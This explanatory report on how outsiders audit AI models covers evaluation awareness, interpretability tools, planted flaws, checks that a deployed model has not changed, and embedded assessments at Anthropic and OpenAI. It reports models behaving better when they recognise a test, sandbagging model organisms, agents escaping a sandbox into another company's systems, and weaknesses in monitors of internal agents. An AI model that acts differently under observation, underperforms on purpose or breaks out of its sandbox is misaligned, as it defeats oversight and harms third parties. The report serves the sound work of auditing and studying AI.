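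Astra reported 1,132 problems. A program could check 1,089 of them, and 60% of those failed the check, where Liu and Yang had expected at most 10%. Most of the failed reports described something that was there but fell below the threshold of 0.25 in log-odds. Nearly all of these were small steps in the tree-based models, with a median size of 0.15, enough to move a risk of 50% to about 54%. In 15% of the checkable reports, the program found no trace of the problem. The 15% is closer to the share of reports that were invented, while the 60% is closer to the share that would waste a reader's time.

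Astra found the planted flaw in 69 runs and listed it first in 68 of them. An auditor of a real model can't assume that the first problem listed is a real flaw, however, because Astra also listed at least one problem in 21 of the 24 runs on clean models. The first problem on those 21 lists passed the check only 6 times. Liu and Yang suggest having the language model propose problems and a program test each one before a person reads it, which requires only more queries.

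Astra also wrote a formula to imitate each model. The formulas scored 0.976 on average, where 1 is a perfect copy, compared with 0.959 for one fitted by an analyst. But they were longer, with a median of 128 terms against the analyst's 42. An accurate description of a model can include noise the model has learned. Of 601 unexpected relationships that Astra found in the clean models, 11% held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% for random pairs of facts.

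The white-box condition had only six runs, in which Astra was given the weights of the two clean neural networks. Its formulas scored 0.951 with the weights and 0.947 without them, so the weights added little to its descriptions. Because those networks had no planted flaw, the runs did not test whether weights would help to find a fault.

The result also does not carry over easily to language models. The model in the experiment had 25 inputs and gave an exact number in every reply, so Astra could map most of what it does, and a typical run took 16 minutes. The bank's model, by contrast, accepts any text and answers yes or no. The experiment's model is much more like a traditional credit-scoring formula, and for closed models of that kind the experiment is good evidence that queries can find large errors.

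### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a stroke model, which can't distinguish an invented patient from a real one, many language models can distinguish tests from real use at least some of the time. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. The term means only that something in the model distinguishes the two, which may affect its behaviour. This can happen even when the provider is honest, so it is a different problem from a provider recognising an audit.

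Models are good at telling tests from real use when asked. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) gave models transcripts and asked for the probability that each came from a test. Given one transcript from a test and one from real use, four openly available models would give the test transcript the higher probability about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also did well above chance.

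Models mention such suspicions much less often when unprompted. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites the system card of Claude Opus 4.7, which reports that the model voiced awareness of being tested in about 9% of transcripts in one alignment test. In *SayDo* (2026), a study of models that control robots, written reasoning showed suspicion in 19% of hazardous tasks that called for a single reply and 6% of those the model carried out step by step. Most of these cases came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) found rates below 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that all such figures are lower bounds, because a model may recognize a test without mentioning it in writing.

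Anthropic used its autoencoder to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 was aware of being tested but did not say so. It found them on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in 16% of cases in a test of destructive actions during coding, where the model never mentioned a test. In real conversations the figure was below 1%. The method flags a transcript if the description of any one of 50 sampled tokens refers to testing, so the 26% is the share of problems flagged, not how sure the model was. On one test, the tool found less awareness than the model had stated in writing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore treat the figures as useful for comparing tests. As a check, they rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to be more realistic, and measured awareness fell or stayed level on all of them.

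Recognising a test can change a model's behaviour a lot. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that when Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the measured rate of misaligned behaviour dropped to 0%. When researchers dampened the activity in the model that represented being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. In *SayDo*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of the others, though the tasks that made it suspicious may have differed in other ways. Models don't always behave well when they recognise a test. In one episode, a model poured the liquid even after writing that the scene was a simulated test and that refusing might be the correct answer.

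A black-box auditor who sees good behaviour can't tell whether the model always behaves well or only does so in tests. Customers of closed models have even less to go on, because providers withhold the full reasoning, where a model might reveal that it suspects a test. *SayDo* found no sign of awareness in the reasoning summaries of Claude Fable 5.2, and the GPT models returned reasoning too rarely to judge. An auditor with white-box access can look inside the model for signs that it recognises a test, suppress that recognition and repeat the test, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5. This helps only in part, because the suppression may be incomplete, and *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) relays a warning that probes for awareness may respond to the format of a prompt instead. The same paper mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment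 because the model voiced awareness so often.

With black-box access, the remedy is to make tests more like real use. The bank can do that by using its past applications, but an auditor testing for blackmail or sabotage has no similar collection of real cases and has to invent scenarios.

### What auditors can't yet read

The autoencoder for Opus 4.6 produced descriptions of activations that often made false claims about the text the model was reading, and more training did not make these claims less frequent. An auditor can check such claims against the text, but cannot check claims about what the model suspects or intends in that way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trust broad themes more than details, especially themes that recur over several tokens, and look for confirmation by other methods. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports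 that design changes reduced the number of false claims, but that long training could make the tool worse at some auditing tasks.

The tool might also ignore the activation and just restate the text the model is reading. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested this with three models that had each learned a different secret word. The tool gave a different answer for each model when the text was identical, so it must have used the activations. The paper also addresses the problem that each tool fits one particular model, and training a new one for every fine-tuned copy would cost more than the audit.

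Even a trained tool gives limited coverage. It writes about 500 tokens for each activation it describes, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to use it on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. They also have to choose which layer of the model to read. In the hidden-objective experiment, a tool trained on a later layer detected individual quirks but never the reward-model idea that connected them.

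Limits like these have changed the leading research teams' goals. Nanda and colleagues explained in December 2025 that Google DeepMind's team had given up its aim of fully reverse-engineering models to work on more immediate problems. Anthropic's team described a similar change on 3 December 2026, when Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that it now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its current work includes monitoring for misalignment that a model does not put into words, and tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes.

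Lindsey's reasons for the change also matter for testing from outside. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this trend continues, auditors will learn less even from the full written reasoning, and they will have a greater need to read activations, whether or not the tools for doing so are ready.

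### From planted flaws to natural ones

When researchers plant a flaw, they know what an audit should find, but the detection rate may be a poor guide to how often audits find flaws that arise by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training of the kind they used changes a small and readable part of a model, which may make a planted behaviour easier to find than one that developed gradually. Taylor and colleagues suggest that planted flaws can also be harder to find. Their sandbagging models had learned directly to underperform, so they could do it without reasoning about it in writing, whereas a model that planned its own sandbagging might reveal it in its written reasoning. In the clinical test, the flaws were large and of kinds that the instructions named, and the one that went undetected was the weakest of its type.

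*How to train your model organism* (2026) measured how much audit results depend on which model the flaw is planted in. Researchers planted biases in models for clinical use and had an AI auditor look for them. When the auditor could only query the models, its success closely tracked how readily each model stated its bias (rank correlation 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement). Queries will therefore work well in experiments that plant flaws models readily state, but nobody knows how readily models state flaws that arise naturally.

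Planted flaws are more useful for comparing tools on the same target and for showing that a method can fail. If auditors miss a planted flaw, a clean report from the same method on a new model deserves less confidence. Finding the flaw supports only the conclusion that the method can find flaws of that size and kind.

A few relevant cases also arose outside experiments. In one, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Descriptions of its activations suggested that it had become fixed on the idea that the user was not a native English speaker. This led Anthropic's researchers to training examples in which the question had been translated into English but the reply had not. A customer could have found the fault from ordinary outputs, but finding its cause took access to both the activations and the training data.

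## Measurements of whether a deployed model stays the same

The models in those experiments did not change during the audits. But the provider of a deployed service can change it after an audit, and the result then describes a system that is no longer running. Several research groups have therefore tried to measure from outside whether services change.

### An early study and its test questions

The best-known early attempt is *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on the same questions. Accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of the model's code that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Many readers concluded that OpenAI had made the model worse.

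Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, pointed out that every number in the test was prime, so a model would score 100% by always answering "prime" and zero by always answering "not prime". They argued that GPT-4 had mostly switched from habitually giving the first answer to habitually giving the second. The measured fall in usable code was also misleading, because the June version put formatting marks around its code and the test counted these as errors. When Chen and colleagues later added composite numbers, accuracy fell only from 84% to 51%. On a set that is half primes, a model scores about 51% by always giving the same answer. The June version still did badly, but the first figures had greatly exaggerated the change.

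Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) also note in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that the study compared two openly different versions. It therefore measured how an announced update can change a model's answers, not whether a model with a fixed name stays the same.

### Hourly checks on 189 services

Testing whether a deployed model stays the same requires frequent checks, and benchmarks are expensive to repeat. One project, DailyBench, ran a benchmark on five models four times a day and ended after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

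Chauvin and colleagues developed a much cheaper check that uses token probabilities. They send a service the single letter "x", ask for one token, and record the probabilities of the most likely first tokens. These probabilities fluctuate even between identical requests, partly because servers process requests in batches and spread them over different machines, so the researchers compare the average of 24 hourly readings with the average of the next 24. Most changes to a model alter all its weights slightly, so they tend to affect even the reply to a meaningless prompt. In laboratory tests on small open models, the method detected changes slightly better than 100 algebra questions did. Hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $332 for the algebra questions.

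Researchers monitored 189 endpoints (individual models at individual providers) for more than four months in 2025 and found 37 suspected changes on 29 of them, a rate of 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three of the suspected changes affected open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) served by hosting companies. When they asked some of the providers to confirm earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks didn't answer, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

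The researchers detected no changes in OpenAI's own 19 endpoints over a combined 6.9 years of observation. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.4 changes per endpoint per year. They also set a high threshold, at least 12 standard deviations above an endpoint's usual variation, so they could have missed small changes. Their method also cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware.

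Its main weakness is that it needs token probabilities, and only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, returned them. GPT-6 Astra doesn't, so the bank would have to work from the text of its answers.

### Comparing two sets of answers

*Model equality testing* is the general name for checking whether two services give answers from the same distribution. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) brought several kinds of API audit together under this heading. A typical test has five steps:

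1. The tester chooses some prompts and sends them, with the same settings, to the service under test (the target) and to a version of the model that the tester trusts (the reference).
2. Because answers vary, the tester repeats each prompt several times and ends up with two piles of answers.
3. The tester calculates how far apart the piles are, for example by comparing answers character by character.
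4. The tester shuffles all the answers together, deals them into two new piles at random and measures the distance again, several hundred times. This shows how large a gap chance alone would produce.
5. If the real gap is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the tester rejects the idea that the two services are the same.

Suppose the reference answers "yes" to a borderline loan application 60 times out of 100, and the target does so 40 times. A gap of 20 points or more appears in fewer than 1% of shuffles, so the tester concludes that the services differ. With the 5% threshold, a tester who checks an unchanged service every week should expect two or three false alarms a year.

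Passing such a test is weaker evidence than failing it. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied these tests to resellers of closed models, cautions that a pass doesn't certify that a seller is supplying the real model, because the test covers only the answers it sampled.

### A test that needs the weights

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, reduced the number of calls to the target model to one per prompt. They send 100 ordinary user prompts once each to the target, and 100 times each to a reference copy of the model on their own computer. They score every answer based on how far down its tokens appear in the reference model's list of likely next tokens. They then find where the target's score falls among the 100 reference scores for the same prompt. If the models are the same, every position is equally likely, so the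 100 positions should be spread evenly from lowest to highest. They reject the hypothesis that the models are the same if chance would produce positions this uneven less than 5% of the time.

The test was run on simulated providers that secretly replaced some share of the answers, from none to all. A provider can save money by substituting a quantized model, which stores each weight with fewer bits. Averaged over all the shares, the test caught 4-bit versions of three models between 39% and 64% of the time. It caught the 8-bit versions only 5% to 13% of the time, little better than its false-alarm rate. It caught hidden instructions that removed a model's safety limits 86% to 90% of the time.

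The test reported a difference in 96% of repeated trials for a small Llama model served by Nebius and in 99% for the same model served by Novita, compared with 9% when the researchers ran the model themselves on a different chip. For a Mistral model served by Hugging Face, it reported a difference in 19% of trials, while an older test that compares characters did so in every trial. The older test's figure fell to 21% once the researchers restored a space missing from the start of the provider's replies. The tests can therefore pick up differences that may not matter to anyone.

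### A fingerprint made of obscure facts

A tester can't run a closed model on their own computer, so the reference has to be the developer's official API. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) introduces knowledge-boundary fingerprinting, a test designed for this situation and meant for checking companies that resell access to closed models.

To test whether a reseller is serving the official model, the researchers first ask the official model for obscure facts with numerical answers, such as the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane. They keep the questions to which it repeatedly gives the same answer. Even a wrong answer is useful if it is repeatable, because other models are less likely to give the same wrong number. The researchers then ask the official model the questions again to measure how often its answers change. Claude Opus 4.6 changed its answer on 4.3% of 681 questions, and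 allowing for sampling error raises the permitted rate to about 6.4%. Finally, they send the questions to the reseller and flag it if its answers differ from the official model's original ones significantly more often than the permitted rate.

The first 16 models needed between 105 and 681 questions each, sent up to ten at a time. One audit of GPT-6 Astra costs about $0.67, excluding the cost of preparing the questions. Preparing them for six leading models cost $7.07 in total.

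The test caught all 155 cases in which the researchers substituted a cheaper or similarly priced model. It raised no false alarms in 16 checks on the right model or in 28 later checks, but 44 checks are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of nearly 7%. It missed 13 of 85 cases in which a more expensive model replaced a cheaper one, because the stronger model gave many of the same correct answers. When only some requests went to a substitute, two rounds of questions caught the change 95% of the time only if the replaced share reached between 15% and 55%, depending on the models. None of nine services running quantized versions failed, so a service can pass after a modest change to the model.

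In the field, Fang and colleagues tested 42 endpoints from eleven resellers and flagged 12. Ten of the 12 were sold as Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, the two most expensive models in the survey. One reseller's "Opus 4.6" gave a different answer to 47.9% of the questions. Seven resellers offered Opus at both a lower and a higher price, and the test flagged five of the cheaper versions and one of the more expensive ones. This pattern looks a lot like substitution, but the researchers say that establishing the cause would require independent evidence.

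They also used their questions to test whether models changed over time. After seven weeks, all 16 models still matched their March 2026 answers. After nine weeks, the share of questions on which Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B-A17B departed from its earlier answers had risen from 1.7% to 7.8%, and the researchers found the same shift on Alibaba's own API. Meta's Llama 4 Scout also failed, but so narrowly that chance could explain it. In September they retested 11 models, and only GLM-5, from the Chinese company Z.AI, had changed, with its share rising from 4.2% to 16.5%. No model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google failed a retest. This is good evidence that nobody had swapped those models for very different ones, but it can't rule out changes as small as quantization.

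### The choice of reference

What an equality test can catch depends mostly on what the tester compares the service with.

| Reference | Available for | What the comparison can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tester's own copy of the weights | Open-weight models | Substitution, hidden instructions or heavy quantization by the hosting company | Changes too small for the test, such as 8-bit quantization |
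| The developer's official API, queried at about the same time | Closed models bought from a reseller or cloud provider | Substitution or added instructions by the seller | Changes by the developer, which affect both sides |
| Stored past answers from the same service | Any model | Changes since the tester stored the answers, whoever made them | Whether the service was the right model to begin with, and what caused a change |

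The bank buys directly from the developer, so only the last of these is open to it. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) frames the question as whether the model's parameters at the time of the check equal those at the start. To check this, the bank must have stored suitable answers from the model before anything changed. Its 400 yes-or-no answers would be a weak fingerprint, because two quite different models might agree on nearly all of them. Obscure numerical questions would work better for detecting a change. To find out whether an update affects loan decisions, the bank can rerun its internal benchmark before adopting it, a precaution much like the one in *Test Before You Deploy* (2026).

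A dishonest provider could also learn to recognise the test. A service that receives the letter "x" every hour could easily treat those requests differently. Zhu and colleagues use ordinary user prompts for this reason, and Fang and colleagues generate new questions as needed.

### Faults that developers have disclosed

After a fault, developers sometimes explain what went wrong, which outside tests rarely reveal. Anthropic has published two detailed accounts, *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026), which together cover six faults. The later three concerned products built around the model, chiefly Claude Code, a program for software developers.

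| What went wrong | When | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs | From 5 August 2025; fix began on 4 September | 0.8% of requests at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Misconfigured servers produced stray output, such as Thai characters in English replies | 25 August to 2 September 2025 | Some replies from Sonnet 4, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 |
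| A compiler fault sometimes removed the likeliest next token | Late August to 4 September 2025, and to 12 September for Opus 3 | Haiku 3.5, and probably some replies from Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 |
| Claude Code's default reasoning effort dropped from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April 2026 | Everyone who kept the default |
| Claude Code kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April 2026 | Sessions that had been idle for over an hour |
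| A new instruction limited final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more | 16 to 20 April 2026 | A 3% drop on one coding-quality test |

Users began complaining about Claude's replies in early August 2025, but Anthropic didn't open an investigation until the end of the month. Its benchmarks hadn't detected the problem because they were noisy and because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a damaged reply could still end in a correct answer. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Each fault also caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause.

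Although the average rate was low, about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server, and later messages in the same conversation were likely to go there too. At the initial rate, a customer sending 400 separate test requests would have had about three of them misrouted, far too few to notice in a benchmark score. The fingerprint test would probably also have missed the misrouting, since it works only when at least 15% of the answers come from another model.

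Anthropic traced all three faults of 2025 to its infrastructure. A promise to keep the weights fixed would therefore not have prevented the drop in answer quality. The company also stated that it never reduces quality because of demand or server load, but outsiders cannot check this. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic status*, mentions an earlier fault that affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours.

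In 2026, users again noticed problems before Anthropic's tests detected them. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, reported their complaints on 14 April, nine days before Anthropic reset usage limits for subscribers. The company had tested the word limit for several weeks without seeing a loss of quality, and found the 3% drop only when it ran a broader set of tests after the complaints. Two unrelated experiments had hidden the deleted reasoning from its engineers, and Anthropic has since promised that more of its staff will use the public version of Claude Code. The API was not affected, so an auditor who tested Claude through it in those weeks could have correctly reported no change while people using the same model in Claude Code got worse results.

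User complaints alone aren't a reliable measure of whether a deployed model has changed. OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* examined user reports about the coding model GPT-5-Codex, including complaints that tasks had become slower. OpenAI's measurements showed that response times had improved overall. In a few sessions, users did wait longer because the model had been retrying tasks with longer time limits, not because the service had slowed down.

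Public notices can be much less informative than these accounts. In October 2026, OpenAI opened an incident titled *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance*. The first update listed three affected parts of the API but didn't explain what had got worse, so a customer who read it would have known to rerun some tests without knowing which ones.

### What a snapshot guarantees

A snapshot protects a customer from one kind of change, the replacement of one model version by another. Many providers also offer aliases, which are names they move to newer versions as these come out. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found that all nine developers it examined offer dated or otherwise versioned names, but only five document that customers can stay on a particular version, and two publish a central list of the version each alias currently points to. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through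 ten documented releases in nineteen months. A customer who tested only the first release and never read the release notes would have relied on that result for a series of new models.

Setting the temperature to zero or fixing the random seed makes a model version's answers more repeatable, but the provider can still replace that version.

Even with a snapshot, the customer has to trust the provider about what is running, because the model name in an API reply is the provider's own statement. Abraham and Bucknall found no developer that gives outsiders a way to confirm that the weights, hidden instructions and classifiers behind the name match those in its published safety tests. Replicate, a company that hosts models, comes closer by labeling each version with a hash, a code computed from the version's contents, and keeping old versions available. An evaluator who has noted the hash can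 request the same version later, but unless they have the files, they still have to trust Replicate to apply the hash honestly.

Providers eventually withdraw their snapshots. Anthropic removed Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's cloud service Bedrock listed it until 10 September. Cohere withdrew a version of its Command R model in September 2025, but Bedrock served it until August 2026. An auditor who missed the first deadline could use the extra months, but a model may behave differently on another company's service. For example, Microsoft's Azure runs OpenAI's models with default content filters that OpenAI's own API doesn't have.

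Once the last provider withdraws a closed model, outsiders can't repeat an old audit, settle a dispute about its results or run a test invented later. With an open-weight model, anyone who kept the files can still do all three. If an applicant the bank refused in March complains after the snapshot is withdrawn, the bank can't rerun the application on the same model and will have only the request and reply it saved at the time.

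## Records of what developers disclose and what assessors are shown

Outside tests can show that a service has changed but rarely why, and they can't reach models that a developer uses only internally. To learn about either, outsiders depend on what the developer publishes and whom it gives access. Reports, contracts and announcements are good evidence of what a developer agreed to disclose, but weaker evidence about its models, because the developer chose much of the content.

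### What developers publish

Researchers at Stanford and other universities compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which compares what developers disclose. The December 2025 edition scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about how each builds its main model, what the model can do and what happens after release. A company earns a point for each question it answers in enough detail. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The researchers had changed some of the questions and added companies since the previous edition, so the fall may overstate how much more secretive the industry became. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power used for training, and the use and effects of their models after release.

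Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* scores OpenAI 0 on its disclosure of how it acquires training data. The report quotes the company's documentation for o3 and o4-mini, two older reasoning models. The documentation lists public information on the internet and information from partners, users, trainers and researchers, an answer that would fit almost any large language model.

A high score shows that a company discloses a lot, but not that the disclosures are true or that the model is safe.

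### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues doubt that publication alone could ever be enough, because many important details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. Since some audits are much more thorough than others, they propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence readers can place in an auditor's conclusion.

At the lower levels of audit, auditors rely heavily on information from the company, and their conclusions mainly cover one system. At the higher levels, they rely less on that information and examine the whole organisation. Suppose a developer claims to monitor all its internal AI agents for misbehaviour. An auditor at a low level might read the developer's description of the monitor and test a copy of it. A more thorough auditor would check live records for agents that go unmonitored and interview the staff who handle the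 alerts. At the highest level, the auditor would also have to establish that the company had not faked the records.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommended it as a baseline for all frontier developers. They wanted the leading companies to soon reach AAL-2, which requires more access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at company-wide risks. Practice had not gone beyond AAL-1 because developers who granted deeper access could influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment.

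OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from the company's contracts with assessors. The contracts required assessors to submit any publication for OpenAI's written approval, and treated an unreleased model's outputs and the terms of the agreement as confidential. Some assessors received substantial access under these terms, including early versions of models, versions with fewer safeguards and the full text of the models' reasoning. OpenAI offered to pay all assessors, and never made payment depend on the results.

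Brundage and colleagues judge that the two highest levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. An auditor who has to rule out deception can't accept the company's word for which model is running or whether its logs are complete, and there is no established way to check these things independently. Abraham and Bucknall found no developer that lets outsiders confirm which weights and classifiers are behind a model name. There are also too few people to do these audits. Brundage and colleagues call for accrediting auditors, setting up a body to oversee them, and running early trials of AAL-3 and AAL-4 at the leading companies.

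### The first assessors inside

In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators work inside the developer with access to its internal systems and staff. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) compares this to the work of inspectors in nuclear power stations, banks and meat plants. The paper, which comes mainly from GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, describes two early cases of embedded assessment.

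In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent one person to Anthropic for three weeks to attack part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. METR found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. No outsider could have found them through the API, since customers never deal with that system.

The other case followed an accident during internal testing, in which OpenAI's models escaped their sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them off the internet, and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Staff from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August investigating how the agents had behaved. They couldn't query the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material to review that they had to give much of the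 analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

The incident strengthened the argument for letting evaluators work inside AI companies. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that nobody could have caught the problem by testing the finished model, because it arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may appear while a company is using a model internally, long before release, and may depend as much on the company's monitors and procedures as on the model.

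### The September promises

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators whether or not its rivals did the same. On 12 September, Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised "employee-like access" to internal systems. According to Charnock and colleagues, Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also expressed general support.

OpenAI then published four areas for outside assessment and seven principles for the work. Constantin (2026) summarised them on 22 September in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. Much of what OpenAI published concerns safety cases, which are structured arguments that a company is adequately managing the risks of an activity. OpenAI wanted assessors to check whether the evidence holds up and whether staff follow the conditions in the argument. Developers would get time to fix problems before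 publication and could request redactions.

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access, and that the company was also working with SecureBio and Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees got workspace and company equipment. Anthropic kept the power to require redaction of some sensitive findings.

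"Employee-like" can mean many things, since a company's own staff don't all see the same systems. Charnock and colleagues break the idea into seven questions:

1. What systems and practices can evaluators examine?
2. How can they gather information?
3. How long does the assessment last?
4. When does it take place?
5. What terms govern it?
6. What can evaluators publish?
7. To whom can they take serious concerns?

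They recommend giving evaluators the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers. The developer should also grant any further request unless it has a specific reason to refuse, and should share that reason.

### METR's assessment of research at Anthropic

METR had already begun a different project at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. It was not paid,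 but it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data.

Anthropic is probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate is based on Anthropic's version of an index that combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR calculates that the score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

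Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR says the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. Even the lower estimates point to some acceleration, but its size is uncertain, and the benchmarks provide little evidence about work without clear right answers.

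METR had far more access than a customer gets, but *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR lacked unrestricted access to internal systems and unreleased models. Anthropic could also redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic told METR that it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers.

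METR was free to share its main conclusions and to say whether they depended on redacted material. It also listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are, which is much better than redactions they can't see. They still can't check the reasoning, and the conclusions depend heavily on METR's judgment because much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

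On the same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which assessed a section of a report Anthropic had written in August. METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it disagreed with Anthropic about the company's early warning threshold, and thought it plausible that the models had already crossed it. The redaction terms did not stop METR from publishing a conclusion that was awkward for Anthropic, but one case can't show that they never would.

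### OpenAI's pilot

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit research lab) and Goodfire (a company that studies the inner workings of models). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* described its terms in unusual detail. The table compares those terms with the recommendations of Charnock and colleagues.

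| Question | What Charnock and colleagues recommend | What Transluce agreed with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What to examine | At least the monitoring of internal agents, their security controls and permissions, and model alignment | Selected tests that OpenAI uses to measure alignment after training |
| How to gather information | Access on a par with comparable employees | A handful of models with their full reasoning, past transcripts and safety case documents; OpenAI decides on further requests |
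| How long | Continuously | Six weeks |
| When | All the time, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes | From early December 2026; both sides intend a fuller assessment in early 2027 |
| Terms | Access, security, independence and legal protection settled in advance | No payment; OpenAI approves the staff and covers computing costs |
| Publication | Detailed reports at least quarterly, with a narrow right of redaction for the developer | One report under Transluce's editorial control; OpenAI can request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private |
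| Serious concerns | To a senior employee, then the board or a similar body, and in extreme cases a government | To OpenAI's executives and an independent safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |

Transluce says this access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. It will publish a list of what it requested and what OpenAI refused, and the safety committee will receive the full, unredacted findings. The rule on internal-only models is a serious restriction because outsiders have no other way to test those models.

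In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research announced that six people would work inside OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert human control or the training of their successors. They would assess four claims: that training had not encouraged subversion, that strong tests did not bring it out, that models had not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

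Apollo planned two public reports, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the announcements that set out the terms. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee says in conversation only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so.

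METR's assignment covers misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success at tasks. METR can sample versions of the model saved during the run, read records of its behaviour and set its own priorities within the agreed limits. OpenAI also plans to have METR test its monitors. Goodfire will analyse the internals of models to help monitor and debug training. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz remarks that this looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire's findings may be very useful to OpenAI, but a customer should probably not treat them as an independent assessment.

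The pilot is too new to judge by its results. Transluce's access was due to start only in early December, and Apollo's assessment is meant to run into 2027.

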